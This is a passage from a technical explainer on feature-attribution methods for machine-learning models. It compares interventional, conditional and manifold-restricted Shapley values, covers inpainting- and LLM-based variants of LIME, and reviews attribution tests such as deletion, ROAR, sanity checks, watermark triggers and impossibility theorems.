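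The conditional result seems to break the axiom that a player who changes nothing gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues point out that the axiom is about the value function v, not the model. Under the conditional definition, learning the second entry changes v because it reveals the first. The axiom therefore holds for the game but not for the model, and they argue that people who use explanations care about the model.

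The conditional split also depends on how many copies of a feature the dataset contains. If a third database recorded home ownership, each entry would get a third of the credit, even though the model had not changed. An important feature with many near-duplicates can therefore look minor.

### Why an explanation might need unrealistic inputs

Janzing and colleagues base their argument on causation. They distinguish a feature of a person from the number that someone enters into the program. A person's income and tax may be linked, but the program's output depends only on the numbers entered. Changing one entry while keeping the others fixed therefore shows what that entry does. Observing that someone pays 20 in tax, by contrast, also gives information about their income. In Judea Pearl's theory of causality, the notation for setting the tax entry to 20 is do(tax = 20), which distinguishes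 it from observing a tax of 20.

Setting one of the program's entries does not change the distribution of the others, so the do-operation on these entries directly gives the interventional formula. This does not require knowing how income and tax influence each other in the world.

Unusual inputs can also occur after deployment, and then the model's formula matters a great deal. For example, one of the bank's customers might have an income of 50 and a tax of 20, while the average customer has an income of 40 and a tax of 16. All three linear models give this customer a score of 5, which is 1 above the average. A new law might then lower this customer's tax to 15.

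| Weights on income and tax | Interventional values | Conditional values | Score after the tax cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 5 |
| (0.5, −1) | 5, −4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 10 |
| (−0.3, 1) | −3, 4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

Unlike the conditional values, the interventional values show that the second and third models are sensitive to tax, and in which direction. The same applies when a sensor breaks, someone makes a typing error or a customer lies on one line of a form.

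This example favors the interventional method, because a linear model responds in the same way everywhere. A neural network may respond quite differently to a tax cut than it does, on average, to records spliced together from real ones. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that such splicing is not a controlled study of how a model depends on its inputs. To find out what a tax cut would do, the bank could instead run the model on records with lower tax.

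Janzing and colleagues also tested this numerically. They built linear models, gave some features a weight of zero, and compared both kinds of Shapley value with what they took to be the correct attribution, which was the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. The interventional values were much closer, both on artificial data and on four features chosen at random from a dataset of smartphone motion measurements. But for a linear model, that attribution is exactly the interventional Shapley value, so the test was bound to favor the interventional values. Aas and colleagues report that their method is more accurate, but their test favors the conditional values because it measures accuracy against them.

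*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) avoids this circularity by testing the explanations on specific tasks. Interventional values were more effective for changing a model's prediction. Conditional values found more of the features behind a biological outcome in gene activity data, at least for a sparse linear model. Such a model tends to use only one of several correlated genes, and can easily pick the wrong one. Conditional values give some of the credit to the genes it ignores.

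Interventional values also recovered more of the true genes when training spread the linear model's weights across correlated genes. Someone who wants to learn about biology can therefore spread credit across correlated genes in either the model or the explanation, but both approaches also credit genes that are merely correlated with the true ones.

### Why inputs that never occur might not count

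The case for conditioning starts from the fact that a bank, a patient or an auditor can observe the model's behaviour only on real cases. Frye and colleagues point out that any model can be written in many algebraic forms that agree on all the data. In the home-ownership example, the formula uses the first entry, but as far as anyone can tell from real cases, the model uses home ownership.

The choice between interventional and conditional values matters when checking a model for discrimination. If the other features determine a person's sex, one can replace the sex column in the model's formula with an expression in those features. The new model doesn't use the sex column but makes the same decisions. The interventional value for sex is then zero for everyone, while the conditional value is unchanged.

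To test this, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then continued training with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of the data. Its average interventional value for sex over the data was zero, but the two networks had similar conditional values for sex.

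A defender of interventions could reply that the zero is correct because the new network ignores the sex column. But the network still uses other columns that correlate with sex, so the zero, though accurate, would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the bank treats men and women differently.

Conditional values can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose a model's score equals a person's weekly working hours, which average 42 for men and 38 for women, with equal numbers of each. A woman who works 40 hours gets the average score, and both interventional values are zero. Conditionally, learning her sex first lowers the expected score from 40 to 38, and learning her hours then raises it back to 40. In the other order, the expected score stays at 40 throughout. Averaging the two orders gives sex a value of −1 and hours a value of +1, even though a man with the same hours would get the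 same score. A nonzero conditional value for sex is therefore weak evidence that a model uses sex, either directly or through a proxy.

In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues consider the interventional answer plainly wrong. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99 percent of the points, the features were all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the other 1 percent, the outliers, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the other fifteen. A forest of decision trees learned to detect the outliers perfectly. An explanation of an outlier counted as correct if it gave the first five features the five largest attributions.

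Interventional explanations failed in a quarter of cases when the readings had very little noise and in two thirds when they had the most. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The interventional method fails because it creates outliers and compares the real outlier with them. For example, combining ten readings from a normal point near 0 with the other ten from a normal point near 1 produces a point that looks like an outlier.

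The example shows how badly splices can distort an explanation when the model's task is to detect broken patterns. Still, the correct answer comes from how Frye and colleagues made the data. The anomaly is a mismatch between two groups of features, so the forest has to use both groups to detect it.

They also prove that as a model approaches the best possible predictor, v(S) approaches the true probability of the outcome given the features in S. In that limit, the conditional values describe how the data relate to the outcome and don't depend on which model produced them. Consistent with this, in their experiment on survey data about drug use, the conditional values closely matched those they obtained by retraining the model on every subset of features. This is useful for studying the world, but it is a weakness when someone wants to know what is peculiar about one model.

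Tangent-space projection also gives the same explanation for all models that agree on real data, but the credit it assigns to income and tax depends on their units. The conditional values are 0.5 each in any units.

### Discarding the unrealistic splices

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It defines v(S) as follows.

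1. Choose a region Z that contains realistic inputs, for example the smallest region that holds 99.9 percent of the data, or everything that a trained detector accepts as realistic.
2. Keep the features in S and draw the others independently, as in the interventional method.
3. Discard every splice that falls outside Z, and average the model's output over the rest.

If two models never differ by more than δ inside Z, their ManifoldShap values of v(S) never differ by more than δ, however much the models differ elsewhere. Conditional values lack this guarantee because they also average over the few real cases outside Z. Taufiq and colleagues prove that, among methods that have the guarantee and average the model's output over some distribution, ManifoldShap uses a distribution as close as possible to the interventional one.

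They tested it on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that outputs the first feature. They then changed the model so that it also depended on the second feature, but only outside a region holding 99.9 percent of the data. The table shows how often each method ranked the second feature above the first across 500 points.

| Method | Original model | Model changed outside the region |
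|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | More than 50% |
| Conditional | More than 30% | More than with ManifoldShap |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

If the explanation and the altered model had used exactly the same region, the guarantee would rule out any change for points inside it. So the rise from 4 to 10 percent probably comes from imperfect estimates.

Taufiq and colleagues also built deceptive classifiers for the COMPAS and the Communities and Crime data. These classifiers used race to classify realistic inputs and two made-up columns to classify all others. The interventional method ranked a made-up column first more often than race, and so did the conditional method, because the made-up columns were correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most people and never ranked a made-up column first. But the same detector defined the realistic region for both the deceptive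 classifier and the explanation, whereas a real auditor would have to guess which inputs the classifier treated as realistic.

The compromise works best when many splices are realistic. With the two home-ownership records, only inputs with equal entries are realistic. When the first entry is known to be 1, ManifoldShap discards every splice whose second entry is 0, and vice versa. For all three models, the two entries then get ¼ each, as under the conditional method. The bank's data lie on a line, and a splice of two customers with different incomes is never on it, so nothing is left to average unless the realistic region is widened to include points near the line. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that ManifoldShap becomes less accurate about which inputs the model uses when the data are sparse or low-dimensional. Photographs are an example of such data.

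Another approach keeps every splice but multiplies the model's output by the input's probability density, so that unrealistic inputs have little influence. Taufiq and colleagues show that this can hide the model's dependence on a feature. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let the model be f = e^(x₁²/2). The density is proportional to e^(−x₁²/2) × e^(−x₂²/2), so multiplying it by f leaves only e^(−x₂²/2). The explanation then gives x₁ no credit, although the model depends only on x₁. Qiu and colleagues' realism score, which multiplies the classifier's output in a similar way, is open to the same objection.

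The methods answer different questions, and much of the dispute disappears once a reader has chosen one.

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Interventional | How does the output change, on average, if someone sets this entry and leaves the others alone? |
| Conditional | How does learning this feature change the output to expect for a real case? |
| ManifoldShap | How does the output change if someone sets this entry, counting only combinations inside a chosen region? |

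None of them shows an applicant what would happen if they earned more, because a higher income would also bring a higher tax. Answering that requires a causal model of the world as well as of the program. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that using Shapley values to measure feature importance at all causes mathematical problems. A better way of filling in missing features may therefore not solve every problem.

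### Letting a generative model fill the gap in an image

Researchers cannot look up real photographs that match the visible part of an image, so they use inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hidden part with plausible content. Because this content depends on what is visible, inpainting brings LIME closer to the conditional method.

The realism of the results depends heavily on the inpainter. Lindl and colleagues used LaMa, an inpainting network published in 2022, to cut the Fréchet inception distance between LIME's samples and real photographs from 30.5 with flat patches to 6.7. DeepFill, an older inpainter used in an earlier version of LIME, scored 56.5 in the same test of 10,000 photographs, so by this measure its results were less realistic than flat patches.

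A low distance can also be a bad sign, because an inpainter that always restored the original would have a distance near zero, and every segment would get a score of zero. In one photograph, Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips but left a few traces along the edges, which LaMa used to paint the fruits back in. Widening the mask by eight pixels hid the traces, so LaMa painted background instead, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

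This is another version of the case with two equal features. If the surroundings reveal what the hidden patch contained, the patch adds no information, and a conditional method correctly gives it little credit. But someone who wants to know whether the classifier used the rose hips has to remove them, even if the rest of the picture makes their absence unlikely.

Lindl and colleagues compared the explanations on 100 ImageNet photographs, using Inception-v3, a convolutional network from 2015. They cropped each photograph to the area the explanation marked as important and checked how confidently the network still recognised the object. The crop score is the logarithm of the crop's share of the image minus the logarithm of the network's probability for the object, so lower is better. Stability is the agreement between ten runs on the same image, where 1 means identical rankings. The table gives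 each inpainter's best average crop score across mask widths. The stability figures for both inpainters use masks widened by five pixels.

| Replacement | Distance from real images | Best average crop score | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colour | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.74 | 0.723 | 8.7–9.2 |
| LaMa | 6.7 | −1.82 | 0.852 | 12.1–12.6 |

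LaMa's ratio of area to probability is about 17 percent lower than flat colour's, which is an improvement. The evidence that realism caused it is weak, because DeepFill also beat flat colour on the crop score, despite producing the least realistic images. Widening the mask by eight pixels, which removed the rose hips, gave LaMa a worse average score (−1.69) than widening it by three (−1.82).

LaMa also paints a single version of the missing content, whereas a true conditional value would average over everything that could plausibly have been there. If the missing part of a plate could hold an apple or a pear, the explanation depends on which one LaMa paints. LaMa learned what is plausible from collections of scenes and celebrity faces, and anything it failed to learn also affects the explanation. A reader who sees only the finished map cannot tell whether a low score means that the classifier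 ignored a region or that LaMa put the same thing back.

### Letting a language model fill in words

LIME usually deletes words, which turns a sentence into fragments. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, to replace the missing words and leave the others unchanged. LIME then fits its linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs on only 20 such sentences. The language model is instructed to keep the classifier's predicted label for half of these sentences and to push the other half towards a different label.

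Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on BERT classifiers for three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a post is hateful or offensive. They used 150 texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly. People had marked the words that justified each label, and the researchers measured how well each method's scores separated those words from the rest. On this measure, 1 is perfect and random scores would get 0.5. LIME-LLM beat LIME by 34 percent on reviews, 87 percent on hateful posts and 135 percent on grammar.

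LIME-LLM's largest gain over LIME, on grammar, is less impressive than it sounds. LIME-LLM scored 0.598. Given the size of the gain, LIME must have scored about 0.25, far worse than chance. Reversing LIME's ranking would have given about 0.75, better than LIME-LLM. On reviews, LIME-LLM scored 0.681, integrated gradients scored 0.665, and LIME scored at about chance level.

The test also measures whether explanations agree with human judgment, not whether they reflect what the classifier relies on. The method uses a language model that has learned which words make a review positive. It more often hides words that seem important, such as strong expressions of feeling, and prompts the language model to replace them with words that favour another label. When the classifier's output then changes, the surrogate assigns importance to the hidden words. Such an explanation could match human judgment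 well even if the classifier relied on something else. Ruling this out would require checking that the method can find a strange cue, such as a particular punctuation mark, in a classifier known to rely on it.

The instruction to change the label also means that these sentences are not draws from the conditional distribution. They show what a fluent writer could put in the gaps to change the decision. But controlling the changes seems to help. LLiMe, an earlier method that lets a language model paraphrase the whole text, scored 0.439 on reviews and 0.391 on grammar. A free paraphrase changes wording, tone and syntax together, so the surrogate cannot separate their effects.

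### Estimating conditional values for tables

For tabular data, one can estimate conditional values without generating new records, by running the model on real records and then fitting a second model to predict its outputs from the features in S alone. If the second model is fit by minimizing squared error, it estimates the average output given those features, because that average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error.

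This approach never runs the classifier on altered inputs, so it avoids premise 1 of the argument against saliency explanations, which says that an explanation depends on the model's behaviour at altered inputs. But as in the home-ownership example, outputs on real records cannot show which of two columns with equal values the model uses.

Fitting a separate large neural network to each set of features takes too long because there are so many sets. A table with 8 features has 254 sets that need an estimate, and one with 20 features has more than a million.

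Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, solve part of this problem with TabPFN, a network trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN takes in a whole table of examples and predicts missing outcomes at once, so it needs no further training for each set. It gave the most accurate conditional values in most tests, which used simulated data and five real datasets. Methods based on decision trees were slightly better when the model being explained had abrupt steps, but they took much longer. Olsen and Christensen used only tables small enough that they could cover every set, so larger tables would also require a way to sample the sets.

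In one simulation, Olsen and Christensen drew the eight features from a multivariate normal distribution, so they knew the true conditional values. Methods that assume such a distribution did best, but they became notably worse when Olsen and Christensen used a different distribution. An analyst with real data does not know which assumption holds and has no true values to compare the results with.

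Every estimate of this kind adds the second model's errors to the explanation. These errors are likely to be largest for unusual people, because few records resemble them and the second model has to extrapolate. Decisions about these people are often the ones that most need explaining. Interventional values avoid these errors because two records can be spliced exactly, but the classifier may respond unreliably to the spliced record.

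### What analysts did with the explanations

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the choice between these methods helps the people who use them. It compared eight versions of the Shapley value in a study with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases of possible fraud, credit default and other risks. For each case, they saw the model's risk score and usually a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They then decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The explanations differed only in the version of the Shapley value used, and some cases had no explanation, for comparison.

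The table shows odds ratios for four of the versions, with standard errors. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with cases without an explanation, while those for clarity compare it with the average explanation. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| How the method fills in missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.23 ± 0.14 |
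| Interventionally, from one real record | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.52 ± 0.19 |
| Each feature set to its average | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.49 ± 0.19 | 1.17 ± 0.14 |

Conditional explanations raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by more than half, but no version of the explanations reliably improved accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues consider this a serious risk, because analysts who feel surer without being right more often may stop questioning the model. A moderate effect on accuracy remains possible, since the plausible odds ratios for the conditional version range from about 0.7 to 1.4.

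Realism does not explain the rise in confidence. Setting every missing feature to its average raised confidence almost as much, even though a record made partly of averages may not resemble any real customer. The explanations that participants found clearest came from drawing each missing feature separately, which preserves even fewer of the relationships between features than ordinary splicing does.

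The conditional explanations in the study were also approximate. To produce them quickly, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues gave more weight to background records that resembled the case, then trained a neural network to predict the resulting Shapley values. On average, the network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation in 63 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for the interventional version. The figure was lower, at 53 percent, only for the version that filled in missing features from records altered to change the model's decision. The network reproduced this version and the conditional one least accurately, yet they made participants most confident, with the conditional version having the larger effect.

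## How attributions are tested, and why the tests share the problem

The analysts in the fraud study became more confident without becoming more accurate, so people's reactions are a poor guide to whether an attribution is right. Researchers more often test attributions automatically. The most common test deletes parts of an input and measures how the classifier's output changes, so, like LIME, it depends on the classifier's behaviour at unrealistic inputs.

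### The deletion test

The test has four steps.

1. Rank the pixels of a picture by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked few percent with a fixed value, such as black or the average colour.
3. Run the classifier on the result and record the logit, the probability or, over many pictures, the accuracy.
4. Repeat with more pixels. A faster fall counts as evidence for a better attribution.

Some versions delete the lowest-ranked pixels first and count a slow fall as the good result.

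The output may fall because the deleted pixels contained evidence for the class, or because the classifier responds erratically to damaged images. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, black squares shifted a network's predictions towards classes such as crossword puzzle. Such a network can lose confidence in "dog" no matter which parts of the image the squares cover.

The test can also confirm an attribution it should call into question. In the toy camera with the extra term 10(x₃ − x₂), LIME with a black fill gives the third pixel a score of 4.5, and turning that pixel black lowers the day logit by exactly 4.5, so the attribution passes. But the original classifier gives the same output as the modified one for every real picture, and there the pixel's score is −0.5. LIME and the deletion test use the same unrealistic pictures, so their agreement confirms only that the score describes this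 particular function, including its behaviour where no data constrain it.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent, so the remaining pixels contained enough information for that accuracy. Missing information can therefore explain at most about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost. The rest of the fall came from running the network on pictures unlike its training data, as premise 3 would predict.

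### Deletion measured on logits

Srinivas and Fleuret raise a further objection to tests that record logits. If logits are log densities, as they propose, and deletion turns a picture x into x′, then

fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x) = log [p(x′ | i) / p(x | i)]

The change in the logit measures how much less typical of class i the damaged picture is under the network's implicit density. It doesn't necessarily measure how much evidence for class i over other classes the damage removed. The implicit density can also be a bad model of real pictures. In their standard network, it was higher on average for noisy images than for real ones, so damage can raise a logit.

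The practical problem remains even if one rejects this interpretation. Adding 4x₃ to both of the toy camera's logits leaves every probability unchanged, but after this change, turning the third pixel black lowers the day logit by 1.5 instead of raising it by 0.5.

Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend recording probabilities or accuracy instead. That solves this problem, but the damaged pictures remain just as unrealistic.

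### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute an attribution for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered training set. If the new networks are inaccurate on the altered test set, the attribution must have identified pixels that contained information about the class. Because the new networks are trained on altered images, the altered test images are no longer unlike their training data.

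They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet and two other collections, one of bird photographs and one of food photographs. For each ranking and each amount of removal, they trained five ResNet-50s. The table shows some of the ImageNet results, where lower accuracy means a better score.

| Ranking | Accuracy with 50% removed | Accuracy with 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.13% | 63.53% |
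| Edge detector | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 72.03% | 68.20% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 41.55% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 39.23% | 10.41% |

Gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random guessing. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help, but squaring the gradients before averaging them helped a lot. So did VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the input. Squaring a single gradient map gave only a small gain. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods removed whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, but had no explanation for the difference.

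The main objection to ROAR is that it tests new networks, not the one that produced the attribution. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features. Suppose the bank's model uses only income, and an attribution correctly identifies income. After ROAR deletes the income column, a new model can use tax instead and predict equally well. The correct attribution therefore fails the test, as does an incorrect one that names tax. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing features in stages. A sudden drop in accuracy then shows when the last redundant copy has gone, but not which copy the original model used.

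Their own demonstration has a related weakness. They made artificial data with 16 features that all contained the same interference, while only four also contained the signal. They then deleted features according to a ranking that put the 12 without signal first. A linear model lost accuracy quickly if they did not retrain it, but with retraining the accuracy held until they reached the four informative features. They conclude that retraining exposes a bad ranking. But the original model could benefit from the other 12 features by using them to estimate the interference and subtract it. The ranking was therefore bad at finding features associated with the label, but not necessarily at finding features that the model uses.

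In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated 2026), Song, Cha and Seo found another reason for the large differences in ROAR scores. With half of each bird photograph removed, retrained networks were 71 percent accurate if the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28 percent accurate if they formed one random rectangle. Neither removal pattern depends on any model. The pixels around scattered gaps show what is missing, but a rectangle can cover the whole bird.

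Blurring an attribution makes its highest-ranked pixels clump together. Song and colleagues blurred the maps slightly without using the image or the model, and this improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a variant meant to reduce ROAR's biases. The data processing inequality implies that such blurring cannot add information about the model. In an example they give, a picture has two random pixels and its label equals the first. If an attribution points to either pixel depending on the model, replacing it with a rule that always points to the first pixel improves the score but erases all information about the model.

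Blurring could still make a map more useful, since it marks regions instead of isolated pixels. But a better ROAR score doesn't show that a method explains the model more accurately, and the success of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad may be largely due to the shapes they remove. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing one method's maps brought its score level with Grad-CAM's.

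### Changing the model instead of the input

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the model instead of damaging the pictures. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether its saliency maps changed. They also compared a network trained on correct labels with one that had memorised randomly shuffled labels. If a method's maps look the same for both networks, the maps cannot show what a network learned about the classes.

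Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values as it passes them back through each ReLU unit, failed the weight check. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores changed almost as soon as the top layers became random, but a bird's outline remained visible in the map. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the input's difference from the baseline, so a picture's structure shows through even if the gradients are random.

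Passing the checks is weak evidence, because they require only that a map depend on the weights. The part of a gradient normal to the data manifold can depend heavily on the random starting weights, so it helps gradient maps pass even though the data do not determine it.

Some of the failures may also have come from the choice of images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST picture contains only a digit. A good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network's map may do so too. To tell these cases apart, they built tasks in which they knew what a correct map should highlight. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, each picture showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and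 a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

Gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object in these tasks, and their maps differed visibly from those of random networks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that these checks give no reason to prefer one method to the other. Their evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, so it does not show how often either method succeeds.

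Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues proposed a different check in 2017, in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They add a constant to every input and adjust the network's first layer to cancel it, so the network's output for each picture stays the same. An attribution that changes must depend on something irrelevant to the prediction.

Suppose the toy camera's software adds 1 to every brightness it stores, and the classifier subtracts 1 before computing its logits. The gradient remains (2, 3, −1), but the integrated gradients scores with a baseline of zeros change from (1.2, 0.75, −0.5) to (3.2, −2.25, −1.5), so the second pixel now counts against day. This happens because a stored zero, which used to mean black, now means an impossible brightness of −1. Setting the baseline to a stored value of 1, which now means black, restores the original scores. The check therefore shows that the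 scores depend on how the baseline is specified, but a method can pass it and still be unfaithful in other ways.

### Planted triggers and watermarks

Researchers can also create a known answer by planting a trigger, a mark that appears mainly with one class. They train a network on the marked images, move the mark to the other class to confirm that the network relies on it, and then check whether the attribution highlights it. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bhalla and colleagues, which used this method, the plain gradient almost entirely missed the decisive patch.

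A trigger test without a control cannot detect the opposite error. A method that highlights anything conspicuous will find a conspicuous trigger whether or not the network relies on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added the missing control in a study from February 2026. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a pale, translucent watermark, and trained the same small convolutional network in three settings:

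- In the confounded setting, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced setting, half of each class had it.
- In the remaining setting, no training image had it.

The confounded networks did rely on the watermark. Given one random dog and one random cat, they ranked the pair correctly about 92 percent of the time when the watermark remained a useful clue and 79 percent when it was balanced. The networks from the balanced setting scored about 89 percent in both cases.

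Clark and colleagues then explained every network's predictions on the same test images, with and without the watermark. In all three settings, the pixels in the watermark's position got about twice as much importance as the average pixel when the watermark was present, and about the same as the average pixel when it was absent. The presence of the watermark in the test image accounted for 61 to 70 percent of the variation in these pixels' relative importance across the confounded and balanced networks, depending on the attribution method. Whether the watermark had been informative during training accounted for only 2 or 3 percent.

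Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous features of the image drive attributions far more than what the model has learned does. They found the same pattern in 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles when they changed the lightness of whole images. Brightening an image raised the share of importance given to lightness, and darkening it lowered that share, for four of the five methods and in every training setting.

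A follow-up experiment suggests that part of this happens because some methods multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline. Clark and colleagues inverted the encoding, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and retrained the networks. The watermark then lowered the area's importance instead of raising it under Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, and under one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Integrated gradients mostly showed the same reversal. All three methods use such multiplication or something close to it, and a pale watermark is far from zero in the usual encoding and close to zero in the inverted one. But the other version of relevance propagation and Deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation, still gave the watermark extra importance, so multiplication cannot be the whole explanation.

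High importance on a watermark isn't always a mistake. A network from the balanced setting may use the watermark's pixels to subtract its effect from the animal underneath. The maps showed the most importance on the watermark for networks trained without watermarks, and those networks also classified less accurately when it appeared, scoring 85 percent on the confounded test images, down from 90. The watermark was unfamiliar to them but affected their output, and a faithful attribution should show that. However, the maps failed to distinguish networks that had learned a shortcut from those that hadn't.

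The study covered one small network design and did not include LIME or the plain gradient. It also used absolute values, which hide whether the watermark counted for or against a class.

### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of methods, defined by two properties, can fail at even simple questions.

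- A method is complete if, like integrated gradients, its scores add up to the output for the input minus the baseline output, averaged if there are several baselines.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients and the usual Shapley-based scores have both. Suppose someone wants to know whether brightening a pixel slightly would raise the output. The pixel's brightness is 0.5, the baseline is black (0), and the model depends on this pixel alone. Completeness then requires the pixel's score to equal the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0. The table shows five models that all output 0.5 for this picture.

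| Effect of slightly brightening the pixel | Output for black | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Output rises | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output stays the same | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output falls | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output rises | 1 | −0.5 |
| Output falls | 0 | 0.5 |

A model can behave in any way on inputs near 0.5 and then change its output, before the input reaches black, to whatever value produces the desired score. A small ReLU network can do this because the function needs only a few straight pieces. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

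For any two behaviours near the input, there are therefore two models, one with each behaviour, that get the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a test with two possible answers. If a user relies only on the score, the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

This worst-case result does not prove that the scores are useless for networks people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten small networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted which way the output would change and whether it was unusually sensitive to that feature. Shapley-based scores and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad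 and a version of LIME that samples near the input often did much better on tabular data, but no better than guessing on images.

Running the model on the changed inputs answers such questions directly. To find out whether a pixel matters, one can try random values near its current one and see whether the output moves. If the output never moves, there can be no false alarm. To avoid missing a real effect, one needs a limit L on how steep the model can be. If the effect has size ε and the pixel may change by up to δ, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that n tries detect it with probability

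1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tries give a 92 percent probability of success. For ten pixels that change together, an estimated 20,000 tries are needed for a probability above 90 percent. The number of tries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this search is impractical for a large patch unless the question is narrower. Clark and colleagues asked a narrower question when they tested the confounded networks on images where the watermark no longer indicated the class. The networks' performance fell, which revealed the shortcut without a saliency map.

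### Which failures realistic inputs would prevent

Only some of these failures come from off-manifold inputs.

| Failure | Would realistic inputs prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Deleting random pixels ruins a network's accuracy | Largely, and so does training on damaged pictures |
| Blurring a map improves its ROAR score | No, because the retrained networks are already used to the damage |
| Guided backpropagation ignores the weights on some tasks | No, because the cause is how it passes values backwards |
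| Maps highlight a watermark that says nothing about the class | No, because it happened even when half of the training images had one |
| A complete and linear score hides the effect of a small change | No, because the baseline can be a real record |

The plain gradient has been the most reliable method for questions about very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always be used to determine whether the output is sensitive to a feature, if the change is small enough. On a linear model, most methods recover the effect of any change. These results are about the function the model computes. In the bank example, the gradient correctly predicts how a small change in tax alone would affect the score, even though no real customer's data could confirm or refute that prediction.
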